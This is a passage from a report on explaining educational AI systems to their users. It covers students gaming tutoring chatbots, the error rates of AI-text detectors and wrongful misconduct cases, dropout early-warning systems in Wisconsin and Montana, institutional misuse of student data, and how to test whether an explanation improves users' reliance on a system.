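Much of the spread comes from how the studies count requests. Students in the proof course had about six sessions each. If they had all had the same number, and one session in ten had opened with a request for an answer, 1 − 0.9^6.2, or 48%, of students would have had at least one such session, which matches what Chen and colleagues found. The typical cybersecurity student sent 353 messages. If 3.5% of those asked for a full solution, that student made about 12 such requests in a semester. About 19% of conversations with four or more student messages contained at least one.

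The definitions differ too. Kobler and colleagues count a request for a few lines of code as solution-seeking, but Tompkins and colleagues don't count it as a solution request. An instructor who wants to know whether students keep to a tutor's purpose should therefore write down what counts as outside that purpose before looking at the logs, then report both the share of messages that fall outside it and the share of students who send them.

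### Gaming the tutor

Students behaved this way long before chatbots. Older tutoring programs often gave hints in stages, with the answer in the last one, and some students clicked through to the end without reading, much as students now type "I don't know, tell me" to a chatbot. Researchers call clicking through hints "gaming the system", which Baker and colleagues described in 2008 as exploiting the properties of a program instead of learning. Kobler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 94% of students gamed a system and a 2004 study in which 72% of help-seeking was unproductive.

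This older research makes it doubtful that a purpose message alone will change much. Students who click through five hints in ten seconds do it because they want to finish, not because they believe the program's purpose is to display answers. Kobler and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Murray and VanLehn in which a small amount of friction considerably reduced unnecessary requests for help. Making answers slower to get reduces the incentive to rush, which students still have after they are told what the program is for.

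The opposite problem is help avoidance, where students struggle on without asking for hints they need. Tompkins and colleagues note that it can hold back learning just as gaming can. A stern purpose message might make it worse. A student who reads "Do not use this tutor to obtain answers" may decide that it is too risky to ask about an error message. In the proof course, students with less confidence in their own ability used the chatbot more, so many who read such a warning are likely to doubt themselves. It is safer to begin with what students may ask, as the first screen above does.

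### The comparison nobody made

None of these studies gave some students a message about the tutor's purpose and withheld it from others. Groher and colleagues showed their video to the whole class, so it is unclear whether students would have made more than 47 requests for code without it. Trials that compare restricted tutors with unrestricted ones don't isolate the effect of such a message, because they change what the tool does. Experiments with general messages about what AI is don't either, because those messages don't explain what a particular tutor is for.

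A university could run the missing trial cheaply by showing the purpose message on the first screen to a random half of its students. If 15% of students normally ask for a finished solution in their first conversation and the message lowers that to 10%, the trial needs about 680 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few courses are that large, but a tutor used in many courses would reach enough students in a semester.

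Requests for solutions could fall just because students are taking them to another chatbot. To judge whether the message worked, the university should also compare how many students in each group use the tutor at all and how both groups do on an exam without it.

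## Explaining a system to instructors

Instructors who act on a wrong output can harm someone else, so they need information that students mostly don't need: how often the system is wrong for this type of work and this group of students, what evidence supports the output, how to override it, and which actions they may not take based on the output alone. AI-text detectors are a good test of such an explanation, because a flag is close to an accusation and the instructor usually can't check it.

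### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and 100 of the essays are AI-written. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 80 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so about 10% of the flags are wrong. Now suppose only 20 essays are AI-written, and the detector still catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. That gives 16 correct flags and about 39 wrong ones, so about 71% of the flags are wrong.

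The second example changes two things at once. This table separates them:

| | Detector flags 1% of honest essays | Detector flags 4% of honest essays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI-written essays | 9 of 89 flags wrong (10%) | 36 of 116 flags wrong (31%) |
| 20 AI-written essays | 10 of 26 flags wrong (38%) | 39 of 55 flags wrong (71%) |

In these four cases, a flag is at most 90% likely to be correct, but an instructor who reads "1% false positives" may well conclude that it is 99% likely to be.

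Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, do a similar calculation for a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A flag is right 97.5% of the time if 300 of 1,000 papers are AI-written, but only 47.6% if 10 are. Nobody knows the real number, so they conclude that a flag can't show that a student more likely than not committed misconduct, which is the standard of proof many universities use.

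In fact, a flag from Bassett and colleagues' detector is more likely right than wrong whenever more than 1.1% of essays are AI-written. The threshold is *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of AI-written essays a detector catches and *f* is the share of honest ones it wrongly flags. For this detector, that is 0.01 ÷ 0.91. Most instructors would guess that more than 1.1% of their students use AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that 56% of applicants to one American master's program in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as primarily AI-written, although the program banned AI.

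The false-flag rate is the bigger problem. If the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays but wrongly flags 15% of honest ones, the share of essays that must be AI-written before a flag is more likely right than wrong rises from about 1% to 16%. Instructors therefore need the false-flag rate for writing like their own students', which may be far from the average. "More likely than not" is also a low standard for a decision that could prevent a student from getting a degree.

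Small error rates add up for students, too. If 1% of honest essays are falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If a student's writing style causes the errors, they aren't independent, and a few students will get flagged repeatedly.

### Published error rates

In June 2023, Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, gave a false-positive rate of less than 1% for whole documents in which the detector finds at least 20% AI writing, and around 4% for sentences. The document rate is relevant when an instructor wonders whether a student wrote an essay, and the sentence rate when the instructor is looking at a highlighted sentence. Since July 2024, Turnitin has replaced scores between 0 and 20% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range, according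 to *Advisory* (2026), a memo to instructors at Mount Royal University in Canada.

Independent tests of current detectors on older writing are fairly reassuring. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on applications from three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. It flagged almost none of the essays. They also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. They counted only flags with "high" confidence, so an instructor who acts on weaker flags should expect more false positives.

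In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the AI detectors GPTZero and Pangram on 642 abstracts of published papers. They also had an AI model edit each abstract and write a new one from the paper.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
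| – chemistry only | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| – theology only | 26.6% | 15.2% |
| AI-edited abstracts, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI-edited abstracts, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI-written abstracts, 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The first row covers 306 abstracts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those authors used AI. Karr and colleagues advise instructors to expect more flags outside science and technology. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, so the traditional style of theology doesn't explain the difference. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their unaided writing has changed in a way that sets off detectors. Bassett and colleagues raise the second possibility about students, who now read much AI-generated text and may pick up its habits. Turnitin's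 test of its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019 can't rule this out.

The AI-edited abstracts matter most for courses that allow some help with wording. The model was told to improve the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar, but many students probably ask for the same thing. If a course allows this kind of editing, a flag on an edited essay can be technically correct and still lead to a false accusation.

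Evidence of bias against non-native English writers varies by AI detector. In the best-known study (Liang et al., 2023), seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, but almost none by American eighth-graders, according to Mount Royal University. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin later said its detector showed a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum. Instructors therefore need figures for the product and version their university uses, since a reassuring result for GPTZero is weak evidence about another detector.

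### The evidence behind a single flag

A plagiarism report points to a source that the instructor and the student can both read. An AI-text detector has no such source, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes, so nobody can check its result directly. Any passages it highlights as AI-like are part of the same guess, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

The score is also easy to misread. Turnitin's percentage refers to a share of the text, so a score of 84% doesn't mean an 84% chance that the student cheated. GPTZero instead classifies a text as "AI written", "human" or "mixed" and adds a level of confidence.

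Instructors who want more evidence often look for it in the essay. Bassett and colleagues reject most such evidence, including em dashes, words like "delve" and differences from the student's earlier work. A second detector may share the first one's flaws, and a chatbot can't reliably recognize its own writing.

Isley and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how strong a reader's hunch is as evidence. Admissions officers rated essays without seeing a detector's result, and about half of the essays were AI-written. When the officers leaned toward AI, GPTZero also classified the essay as AI-written 67.8% of the time. If GPTZero's classifications are correct, such a hunch roughly doubles the odds that an essay is AI-written (0.678 ÷ 0.322 = 2.1). A flag from a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones multiplies the odds by 80. A hunch that comes after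 the flag is even weaker evidence, because the instructor is already looking for signs of AI.

Bassett and colleagues go further and argue that no combination of detector results, stylistic signs, changes in style and confessions under pressure can show that misconduct is more likely than not. This seems too strong, since independent pieces of evidence make a stronger case together than each does alone. But evidence that an instructor looks for because of a flag is rarely independent of that flag.

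It is better for instructors to look for evidence that would matter without the flag. Invented references, for example, are misconduct whoever or whatever invented them. Instructors can also ask students to discuss their work, if they announced in advance that this was part of the assessment. Drafts are weaker evidence than they used to be because AI agents can now produce a plausible revision history. Bassett and colleagues also consider it unfair to penalize students for not keeping drafts they were never told to keep.

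### When a flag becomes the case

Turnitin warns in its statement of intended use that its detector may misidentify text and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". It recommends further scrutiny and human judgment. Australian Catholic University (ACU) appears to have treated the detector's flags as proof anyway.

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reports that ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents. Emails and other documents indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay had a score of 84%, asked for more evidence and got back the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months to be cleared. During that time her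 transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job.

ACU's deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. She said it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. She acknowledged that investigations had sometimes taken too long. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of its problems.

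Even if ACU dismissed every case that rested on a flag, the students had already suffered some harm. An instruction not to take "adverse action" on a score alone therefore needs to specify whether that includes opening a case or withholding a result. Otherwise, an instructor can refer a student because of a flag and reasonably believe that any adverse action is someone else's decision.

Washington State University seems to have had a similar problem. It has a policy against using detection as the only evidence, but its review board dismissed 33% of the AI cases it heard between 2023 and 2025 because there was no other evidence, Mount Royal University reports. These cases show that a warning on a company's website or in a policy isn't enough. Warnings may still help, since nobody counted the instructors who read one and dropped the matter.

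Some universities include the warning in their instructions for reading the score. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score "is not proof" of misconduct and that formulaic writing may make a false flag more likely. *Canvas*, a guide from the University of Wisconsin–Superior, suggests meeting the student to share the report and discuss how they wrote the work. It also advises acknowledging at the start that the flag could be wrong, which gives an honest student less reason to get defensive.

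### How to override an output

Instructors who disagree with an output need to know what to press, whether their decision is final and what happens to the original output. With a detector, they should be able to close a flag without giving a reason, and the flag should disappear from the record. If closed flags stay on file, the next instructor may see two of them and take them for a pattern.

With a grading system, the instructor's score should replace the program's, with a short note explaining the change to the student. With an early-warning system, the instructor must be able to add a flag as well as remove one, since they may want to help a student the system didn't flag. The explanation should also state whether anyone monitors overrides, because instructors who suspect that a dean is counting theirs will probably override less, even when they are right.

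Deciding which outputs to check is also hard. Kieser and colleagues suggest looking more closely at students whose predicted pass is uncertain. In their physics example, 20 of the 920 students predicted to pass end up failing. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 920 as uncertain, and these include 12 of the 20 who will fail. About one in eight of the students a teacher checks from that group will be struggling, compared with one in 46 if the teacher picks names at random.

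### Do explanations improve teachers' judgments?

For *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed seven working teachers in China. All seven wanted to know the reasons behind an AI system's assessment of a student, and six said they would challenge the assessment if it conflicted with their own, though they might not do so in practice.

The researchers then built a program that estimates how well a student has mastered a math topic and explains the estimate in two ways. Teachers can change a student's answers to see which ones matter. In one example, a student who got only the first of three questions right had an estimated mastery of 40%, but getting only the second right would have lowered it to 34%. Teachers can also enter their own estimate to see what answers it implies. If the program estimates 52% and the teacher enters 34%, the program shows that a student at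 34% would probably have got all three questions wrong.

To test the program, Wei and colleagues randomly divided 21 trainee teachers into three groups of seven. One group judged students without the program, another had statistics such as the difficulty of each question, and the third had the statistics and the explanations. The table shows the average change between the first and second tests. The first three rows are self-ratings on seven-point scales.

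| | No tool | Statistics | Statistics and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +0.04 | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| Self-regulation | +0.13 | +0.81 | +0.93 |
| Assessment awareness | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.68 |
| Average error in judging mastery (0 to 1) | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.063 |

Reflection and self-regulation rose about as much with the statistics alone as with the explanations. The explanations made a significant difference only to assessment awareness, which covers beliefs about what assessment is for. The group with explanations judged students more accurately on the second test than on the first (p = 0.009), but its improvement wasn't significantly larger than that of the group without the tool (p = 0.46). With seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. All three groups had also tried the full program between the tests, which may have narrowed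 the differences.

The accuracy figures have a further problem. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the researchers measured accuracy against estimates from the same type of model that runs the tool, based on more of each student's answers. Trainees who moved toward the program's diagnosis would therefore tend to look more accurate, even where the model was wrong. One trainee had put a student's mastery at 30%, learned that this would mean the student got everything wrong, and began to question that estimate. That could be learning or over-reliance. The study provides some evidence that explanations changed the trainees' attitudes to assessment, but it doesn't establish that explanations improved their decisions.

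### Trust and distrust at the same time

An instructor's attitude to AI may also be too mixed for a single trust score. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, surveyed 178 instructors at one American university in March 2024. They measured trust and distrust separately and found them negatively related but distinct, and some instructors were high in both.

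An instructor can consistently report both trust and distrust, because the trust items include whether AI makes instructors more efficient, while the distrust items include whether it makes students less inclined to solve problems themselves. Lyu and colleagues also split instructors into "high" and "low" groups at the median, which makes a high-trust, high-distrust group likely unless the two scores are almost exact opposites.

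The comments are more useful for writing explanations. One instructor banned AI in class but admitted having no experience with it. Others took an approach that Lyu and colleagues call "trust, but verify". One of them had ChatGPT summarize census data and checked a sample of the results. Checking is a good habit, but if an instructor finds no errors in a sample of only 20 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, 20 correct outputs in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

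Instructors who were more familiar with generative AI tended to trust it more. This doesn't show that explaining AI increases trust, because people who like a technology are more likely to learn about it. An explanation of a detector may need to reduce trust, since an instructor who takes every flag as proof should trust the detector less after reading it.

### One screen for instructors

An instructor with 150 essays to grade won't read a manual, so the explanation has to fit on one screen, with the most important information first. The example below, which uses invented figures and course rules, is for a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

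1. What the score can't justify: "Don't lower a grade, withhold a result or open a misconduct case because of this score alone."
2. How often flags are wrong: "If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, about 1 flag in 10 is wrong. If 20 are, about 4 in 10 are wrong."
3. Where those figures don't apply: "We tested the detector on history essays of more than 300 words by native and non-native speakers. We haven't tested it on lab reports. It often flags essays that students wrote themselves and polished with AI, which this course allows."
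4. What the score means: "60% means that the program attributes 60% of the text to AI. It is not the chance that the student cheated, and there is no source you can check."
5. What to do next: "Check that the references exist. If you are still concerned, ask the student how they wrote the essay, and tell them that the detector makes mistakes."
6. How to override it: "Press 'Close flag'. You don't need to give a reason, and the flag won't stay on the student's record."
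7. Whom to ask: "The academic integrity adviser replies within two working days."

The limit on action comes first because it protects students even if the instructor reads nothing else. For an early-warning system, the second item should begin with the students the system misses.

The explanation screen should appear before the score. Instructors who have already seen "84%" may pay little attention to anything after it, and they may never see the explanation if they have to click a link to reach it.

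## Explaining a system to administrators

Instructors can override a single flag, but administrators choose the system, set the threshold that determines how many students it flags, decide who sees the output and can change what the output is for. They need to know what each of these options would mean for a whole year group, which an explanation for instructors usually leaves out. They rarely need to know why the program flagged a particular student. Wisconsin published a lot about its dropout scores, but an administrator could still easily have misread them.

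### What Wisconsin's labels meant

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, including test results, race and family income, to estimate the student's chance of finishing high school on time. Staff saw a score from 0 to 100 and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains the purpose of the scores well. It calls them a "starting point for inquiry", encourages schools to combine them with newer local information, and warns that a student without a score may still be at risk.

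Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them. For every 1,000 students, their percentages work out roughly like this:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
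| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The labels clearly carried information, since students in the high-risk group were about ten times as likely as those in the low-risk group to miss graduation. But about 70% of "high risk" students graduated on time, and about half of those who didn't graduate on time had a different label. An administrator who reserved all the help for the high-risk group would have missed them. (The counts are approximate. They imply that 93% of students graduated on time, while the real figure was around 90%.)

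The scores were easier to misread than the labels. According to the department's page, a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances. Among non-White students with a score of about 60, roughly 80% graduated on time. White students had the same graduation rate at a score of about 35. Extra help for students with low scores might explain a little of the gap between scores and graduation rates, because it could raise students' chances above what their scores predicted, but the effects estimated below are too small to explain most of it.

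So the official explanation of the score was wrong in a way that mattered for decisions. A principal who told counselors to start with the lowest scores would have sent them to White students before non-White students who were just as likely to miss graduation. The program was also somewhat less accurate than an early paper had suggested. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 86%.

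### Whether the labels helped anyone

To estimate the effect of a high-risk label, Perdomo and colleagues compared nearly identical students just on either side of the threshold, where one group was labeled high risk and the other moderate risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. A benefit of that size would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no benefit.

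This comparison covers only students near the threshold, and it compares one label with another. It can't show whether Wisconsin was better off with the system than without it.

A label can help only if somebody acts on it. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year. The state offered training and told schools in its guide to act on high-risk students first. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), citing 2023 reporting by Todd Feathers, notes that schools got no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. Nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Without that record, an administrator whose flagged students keep dropping out can't tell whether the help didn't work or the students never received any.

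The department had heard about this problem years earlier. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, describe an unpublished study of how middle-school principals understood and used the system. One of its main themes was that predictions were too weakly linked to help. They also report that schools' own lists of struggling students didn't always match the state's, and that many schools knew this. In August 2026, almost three years after the department stopped providing scores, schools could still read on its page that it was evaluating the system's future.

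Randomized trials of early-warning systems elsewhere have had modest results. In one, which Perdomo and colleagues summarize, about half of 73 Midwestern schools got a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages were no different. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure was also lower in those schools. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results to the first.

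An administrator should also ask whether individual scores are worth having. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of students it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the group picked by a model that also used facts about each student. They argue that helping either group would do as much good, and that a list of struggling schools is cheaper to produce and easier to explain. Five of the state's roughly 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

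Their argument assumes that help raises the chance of graduating by the same few percentage points for anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate. If help instead worked for one in five of the students who would otherwise have missed graduation, choosing 100 students by individual scores would lead to about 7.8 additional graduates, and choosing them by the school-level model would lead to about 6.4. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the school-level model also tends to miss struggling students in good schools. Which list is better depends on how the help works, and administrators are better placed to find that out than the vendor is.

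### Where the threshold comes from

The label "high risk" depends on a threshold that somebody chose, though it sounds like a fact about the student. Wisconsin set its threshold at 78.5 to put a suitable number of students in each category. A student counted as high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk otherwise.

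With a margin of 3 points, a student with a score of 74 was at high risk, because 77 is below 78.5. With a margin of 5, the same student was at moderate risk. When the state changed its tests, the preliminary scores for 2016–17 had larger margins of error, which moved students from the high-risk and low-risk groups into the moderate one, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction. A principal who saw fewer high-risk students that autumn might have concluded that the school was doing better, when the program's predictions had only become less certain.

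Schools in Wisconsin could set their own threshold. This makes sense because they knew how many students they could help, but the department's page doesn't show how many students each threshold would flag.

Montana's early warning system labels students "at risk" if their predicted chance of dropping out is above 15% and "extremely at risk" from 35%. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) reports on interviews with school staff about the system. Many principals who used it intensively knew that the "at risk" group contained a lot of false alarms, but thought it almost certain that "extremely at risk" students needed intense support to graduate. Yet if the prediction is right, a student at the 35% threshold has a 65% chance of not dropping out. The principals may have been describing students well above the threshold, but the word "extremely"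 probably added to their certainty.

Montana's principals also decide who sees the scores. In schools that rarely updated them, the scores seldom reached anyone beyond the principal and the counselor. Schools that updated them several times a year tended to share them with teachers and had graduation rates about 0.8 percentage points higher after allowing for other differences. As Clausen and colleagues point out, the higher rates may reflect other things those schools did, so they aren't good evidence that sharing scores helps.

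### What to show the person who decides

A one-page explanation for administrators could cover the results of local testing, a table of thresholds, the consequences of each error, the help available and a record of approved uses.

Local testing means running the program on last year's students, using only the data that existed when the school would have needed the prediction, and comparing the flags with what happened. The results should be reported separately for each group of students, since Wisconsin's scores meant different things for different groups. Small schools have too few students to do this alone. If 10 students failed last year and the program flagged 6 of them, the true share of failing students it catches could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Combining data from several schools or years would narrow that range.

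The table of thresholds is for the physics system with 1,000 students, 50 of whom will fail without tutoring. The middle row uses the figures from Kieser and colleagues, and the rest are invented. The school tutors every student it flags, at $300 each, and one in three of those who would otherwise fail passes.

| Threshold | Students flagged | Failing students caught | Failing students missed | Total cost | Cost per additional failure prevented |
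|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 20 | 30 | $12,000 | $1,800 |
| Middle | 80 | 30 | 20 | $24,000 | $3,600 |
| Loose | 200 | 42 | 8 | $60,000 | $9,000 |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one means tutoring 120 more students, which costs $36,000. Twelve of them would fail without tutoring, and tutoring would prevent four of those failures, so each failure prevented costs $9,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on the school's priorities, so a vendor who sets the threshold in advance makes that decision for the school.

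Errors do more than cost money. A student the system misses, for example, may have to repeat the course. The budget shows the cost of false alarms but not the harm to missed students, so an administrator under pressure to save money will tend to choose too strict a threshold. Showing both on the same page makes the harm harder to overlook.

The number of places matters as much as the threshold. If the school has 60 tutoring places and flags 80 students, 20 students are flagged but get no tutoring. The page should give the number of places next to the number of flags and, at the end of the year, show how many flagged students got a place.

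### Policy clarity and trust among administrators

Experimental evidence on explaining systems to administrators appears scarce. The trials of early-warning systems randomly assigned schools to use a system, so they can't isolate the effect of explaining it. The Wisconsin and Montana studies didn't vary what administrators were told either. It is therefore an open question whether a table of thresholds leads to better choices than a brochure.

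*The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (Braun and Khafizov, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a survey of 1,809 students, 250 faculty members and 62 administrative staff at a large teacher-training university. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the clarity of the university's AI policy at 3.77, administrative staff at 3.45 and faculty at 3.35. Only the gap between students and faculty was statistically significant. The survey gives no sign that administrative staff find the rules clearer than the other groups do, even though they administer them.

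These averages probably make the policy look clearer than it was. Respondents could choose "difficult to answer", which the researchers treated as missing, and 31% of faculty gave no usable answer to any of the three questions about clarity. Those who didn't know the policy well enough to judge it may have been left out of the averages.

People who found the policy clearer also trusted AI more. With the other factors in the model held constant, a one standard deviation difference in clarity was associated with a 0.22 standard deviation difference in trust. The figure for how useful people found AI was 0.40. Clarity had almost no association with how intensively people used AI (−0.002).

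These findings are only associations. Clear rules may increase trust, but people who already trust AI may be more likely to read the rules, and someone who tends to agree with survey statements will score high on both. The questions were about university policy and AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of how an administrator would respond to an explanation of a particular system.

### Mount St. Mary's University

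The biggest risk with administrators is that they will repurpose a system or its data, which they can do even when they understand its original use. Nevada did this openly when it tied school funding to a dropout score. At Mount St. Mary's, a small university in Maryland, the president's office secretly planned to use a survey much as a school might use an early-warning system.

First-year students filled in the survey during orientation in August 2015. Its introduction called it a valuable tool for learning about themselves and said, "There are no wrong answers." Instructors heard that it would help the university develop better measures for admitting students. The student newspaper later obtained emails showing a third purpose, according to its report *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, published by the free-speech group FIRE. The night before the survey, President Simon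 Newman wrote to the provost: "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th."

The date mattered because the university's official retention rate included only students still enrolled on September 25. Suppose 400 of 500 first-year students return for a second year, a rate of 80%. If 25 of those who would have left anyway are gone before the count, the rate becomes 400 ÷ 475, or 84%, although the university has kept no more students. Newman expected a gain of 4% to 5%.

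Only a small group of faculty and administrators knew about this plan, and the students didn't. One of the group, the dean Josh Hochschild, wrote that the survey's introduction had almost persuaded him, but that using the answers to pick students to dismiss would be unethical. Another had already told Newman that university rules didn't allow it to dismiss students because they seemed likely to fail. The survey went ahead anyway. Newman then asked for a list of students unlikely to finish the year, but his colleagues let the deadline pass without giving him any names. Newman later denied that the goal had ever been to "kick out" students who were doing badly, and the chair of the university's board called the newspaper's account grossly inaccurate.

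A clearer explanation to students would have let them refuse to answer, or answer carefully, but it wouldn't have changed Newman's mind, since he knew what he wanted the survey for. His own email was the explanation that made a difference, because it reached people who could withhold the names. Newman later fired two professors over their criticism of the program, FIRE reports.

### Pasco County

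The school district in Pasco County, Florida, had an early-warning system that used grades, attendance and discipline records to find students at risk of failing. The sheriff's office got data from this system, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*. The Tampa Bay Times revealed in 2020 that the office combined school data with state child-welfare records to list children who could "fall into a life of crime". A single D or F, or a history of abuse, could count against a child. Lieberman (2020) reported in Education Week that slightly more than 400 of the district's 30,000 secondary students were on the list.

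The sheriff's office told the Tampa Bay Times that sharing data was crucial to keeping schools safe. It objected to describing the children as potential criminals, saying the list was also meant to identify students at risk of becoming victims, harming themselves or abusing drugs. But its own manual, as Lieberman quotes it, referred to young people "destined to a life of crime".

Children and parents didn't know about the list. The superintendent, Kurt Browning, told the newspaper he didn't know how the sheriff's office used the data, and two high school principals hadn't heard of the program, according to a secondhand account, Pineapple Report's *Florida Sheriff’s Office intelligence-gathering program labels student youth as future criminals*. Yet the school board had a contract with the sheriff's office that included a statement of purpose.

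If the system had been explained more clearly, parents would probably have objected earlier, and the principals might have too. Browning seems less likely to have resisted, since he defended the data sharing even after reporters had asked him about the list. Stating the early-warning system's purpose more clearly would have done even less, because the sheriff's office understood that purpose but wanted the data for something else, and the district had agreed to share it.

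After the newspaper's report, the US Department of Education opened an investigation into whether the district had broken federal law by sharing the data, according to Florida Politics. In December 2024, the sheriff settled a lawsuit over the wider policing program, admitted that the program had led to repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume it, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). Wilson works for the law firm that represented the families. The lawsuit was about police harassing children and their families, so the settlement doesn't establish that sharing the school data was illegal.

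### A record of approved uses

Both cases involved a use that most of the people affected couldn't have looked up. A school can make new uses visible by keeping a record of every use that someone proposes, including those it refuses. For the physics system, it might look like this:

| Date | Proposed use | Who would see the flags | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Inviting students to tutoring | Physics teachers and counselors | Approved until June, after a test on last year's students |
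| March 3 | Choosing students for the advanced course | Head of physics | Refused, because nobody has tested the flags for this |
| April 20 | Sharing flagged students' names with police | Sheriff's office | Refused, because the school collected the data to offer help with physics |

The refusals are useful because the same request often comes back when a new principal arrives. In Europe, a new use can also bring new legal duties, so the record should show who checked for them. Approvals should expire so that somebody has to review the evidence before the next school year.

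The record should be public, and someone other than the person proposing the use should approve each entry. If Newman had been in charge of the record at Mount St. Mary's, he would presumably have described the survey as a tool for self-discovery.

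## Testing whether an explanation changes trust and reliance

A school can't know whether even a well-written explanation will help readers make better decisions until it tests the explanation on them. Asking whether they trust the system more isn't enough, because they may trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. The school has to count how often people accept or reject the system's outputs, with separate counts for correct and incorrect ones.

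### One hundred outputs

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two similar groups of users decide which ones to accept. Only one group has read an explanation of the system. The numbers are invented:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25 points | 10 points |
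| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 76 |

A decision is correct when someone accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one, so correct decisions total 60 + 10 = 70 and 72 + 4 = 76.

The explanation improved the result in the last row because it made users accept more outputs, and most outputs were right. But it also made users worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A user who accepted every output without looking would make 80 correct decisions, more than either group. Users without the explanation accepted 70 outputs. Accepting 70 at random would give 62 correct decisions, so their judgment added 8. Users with the explanation accepted 88. Accepting 88 at random would give about 73 correct decisions, so their judgment added only about 3.

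Whether the change is an improvement depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. The explanation led users to accept 12 more right outputs and 6 more wrong ones, so it helps overall only if accepting a wrong output does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true of recommended exercises but surely false of AI-text detectors, because acting on a false flag can harm an honest student far more than ignoring a correct flag harms anyone.

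Whether the explanation helps also depends on how often the system is right. If a share *p* of outputs is right and the acceptance rates stay the same, the share of correct decisions is 0.75*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) without the explanation and 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) with it. The explanation therefore increases correct decisions only when *p* is above two thirds. If the system is right half the time, the explanation would lower correct decisions from 62.5% to 55%. A school that tests an explanation in algebra and then uses it in geometry, where the same tutor makes more mistakes, might not notice that the explanation now makes decisions worse.

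An explanation that raised accepted right outputs to 72 and left accepted errors at 10 would be an improvement however serious the errors were. Most results won't be that clear-cut, so the school should decide before the test how many extra accepted errors it would tolerate. If it waits until afterwards, it will be tempted to pick whichever row of the table looks best.

### Running the test

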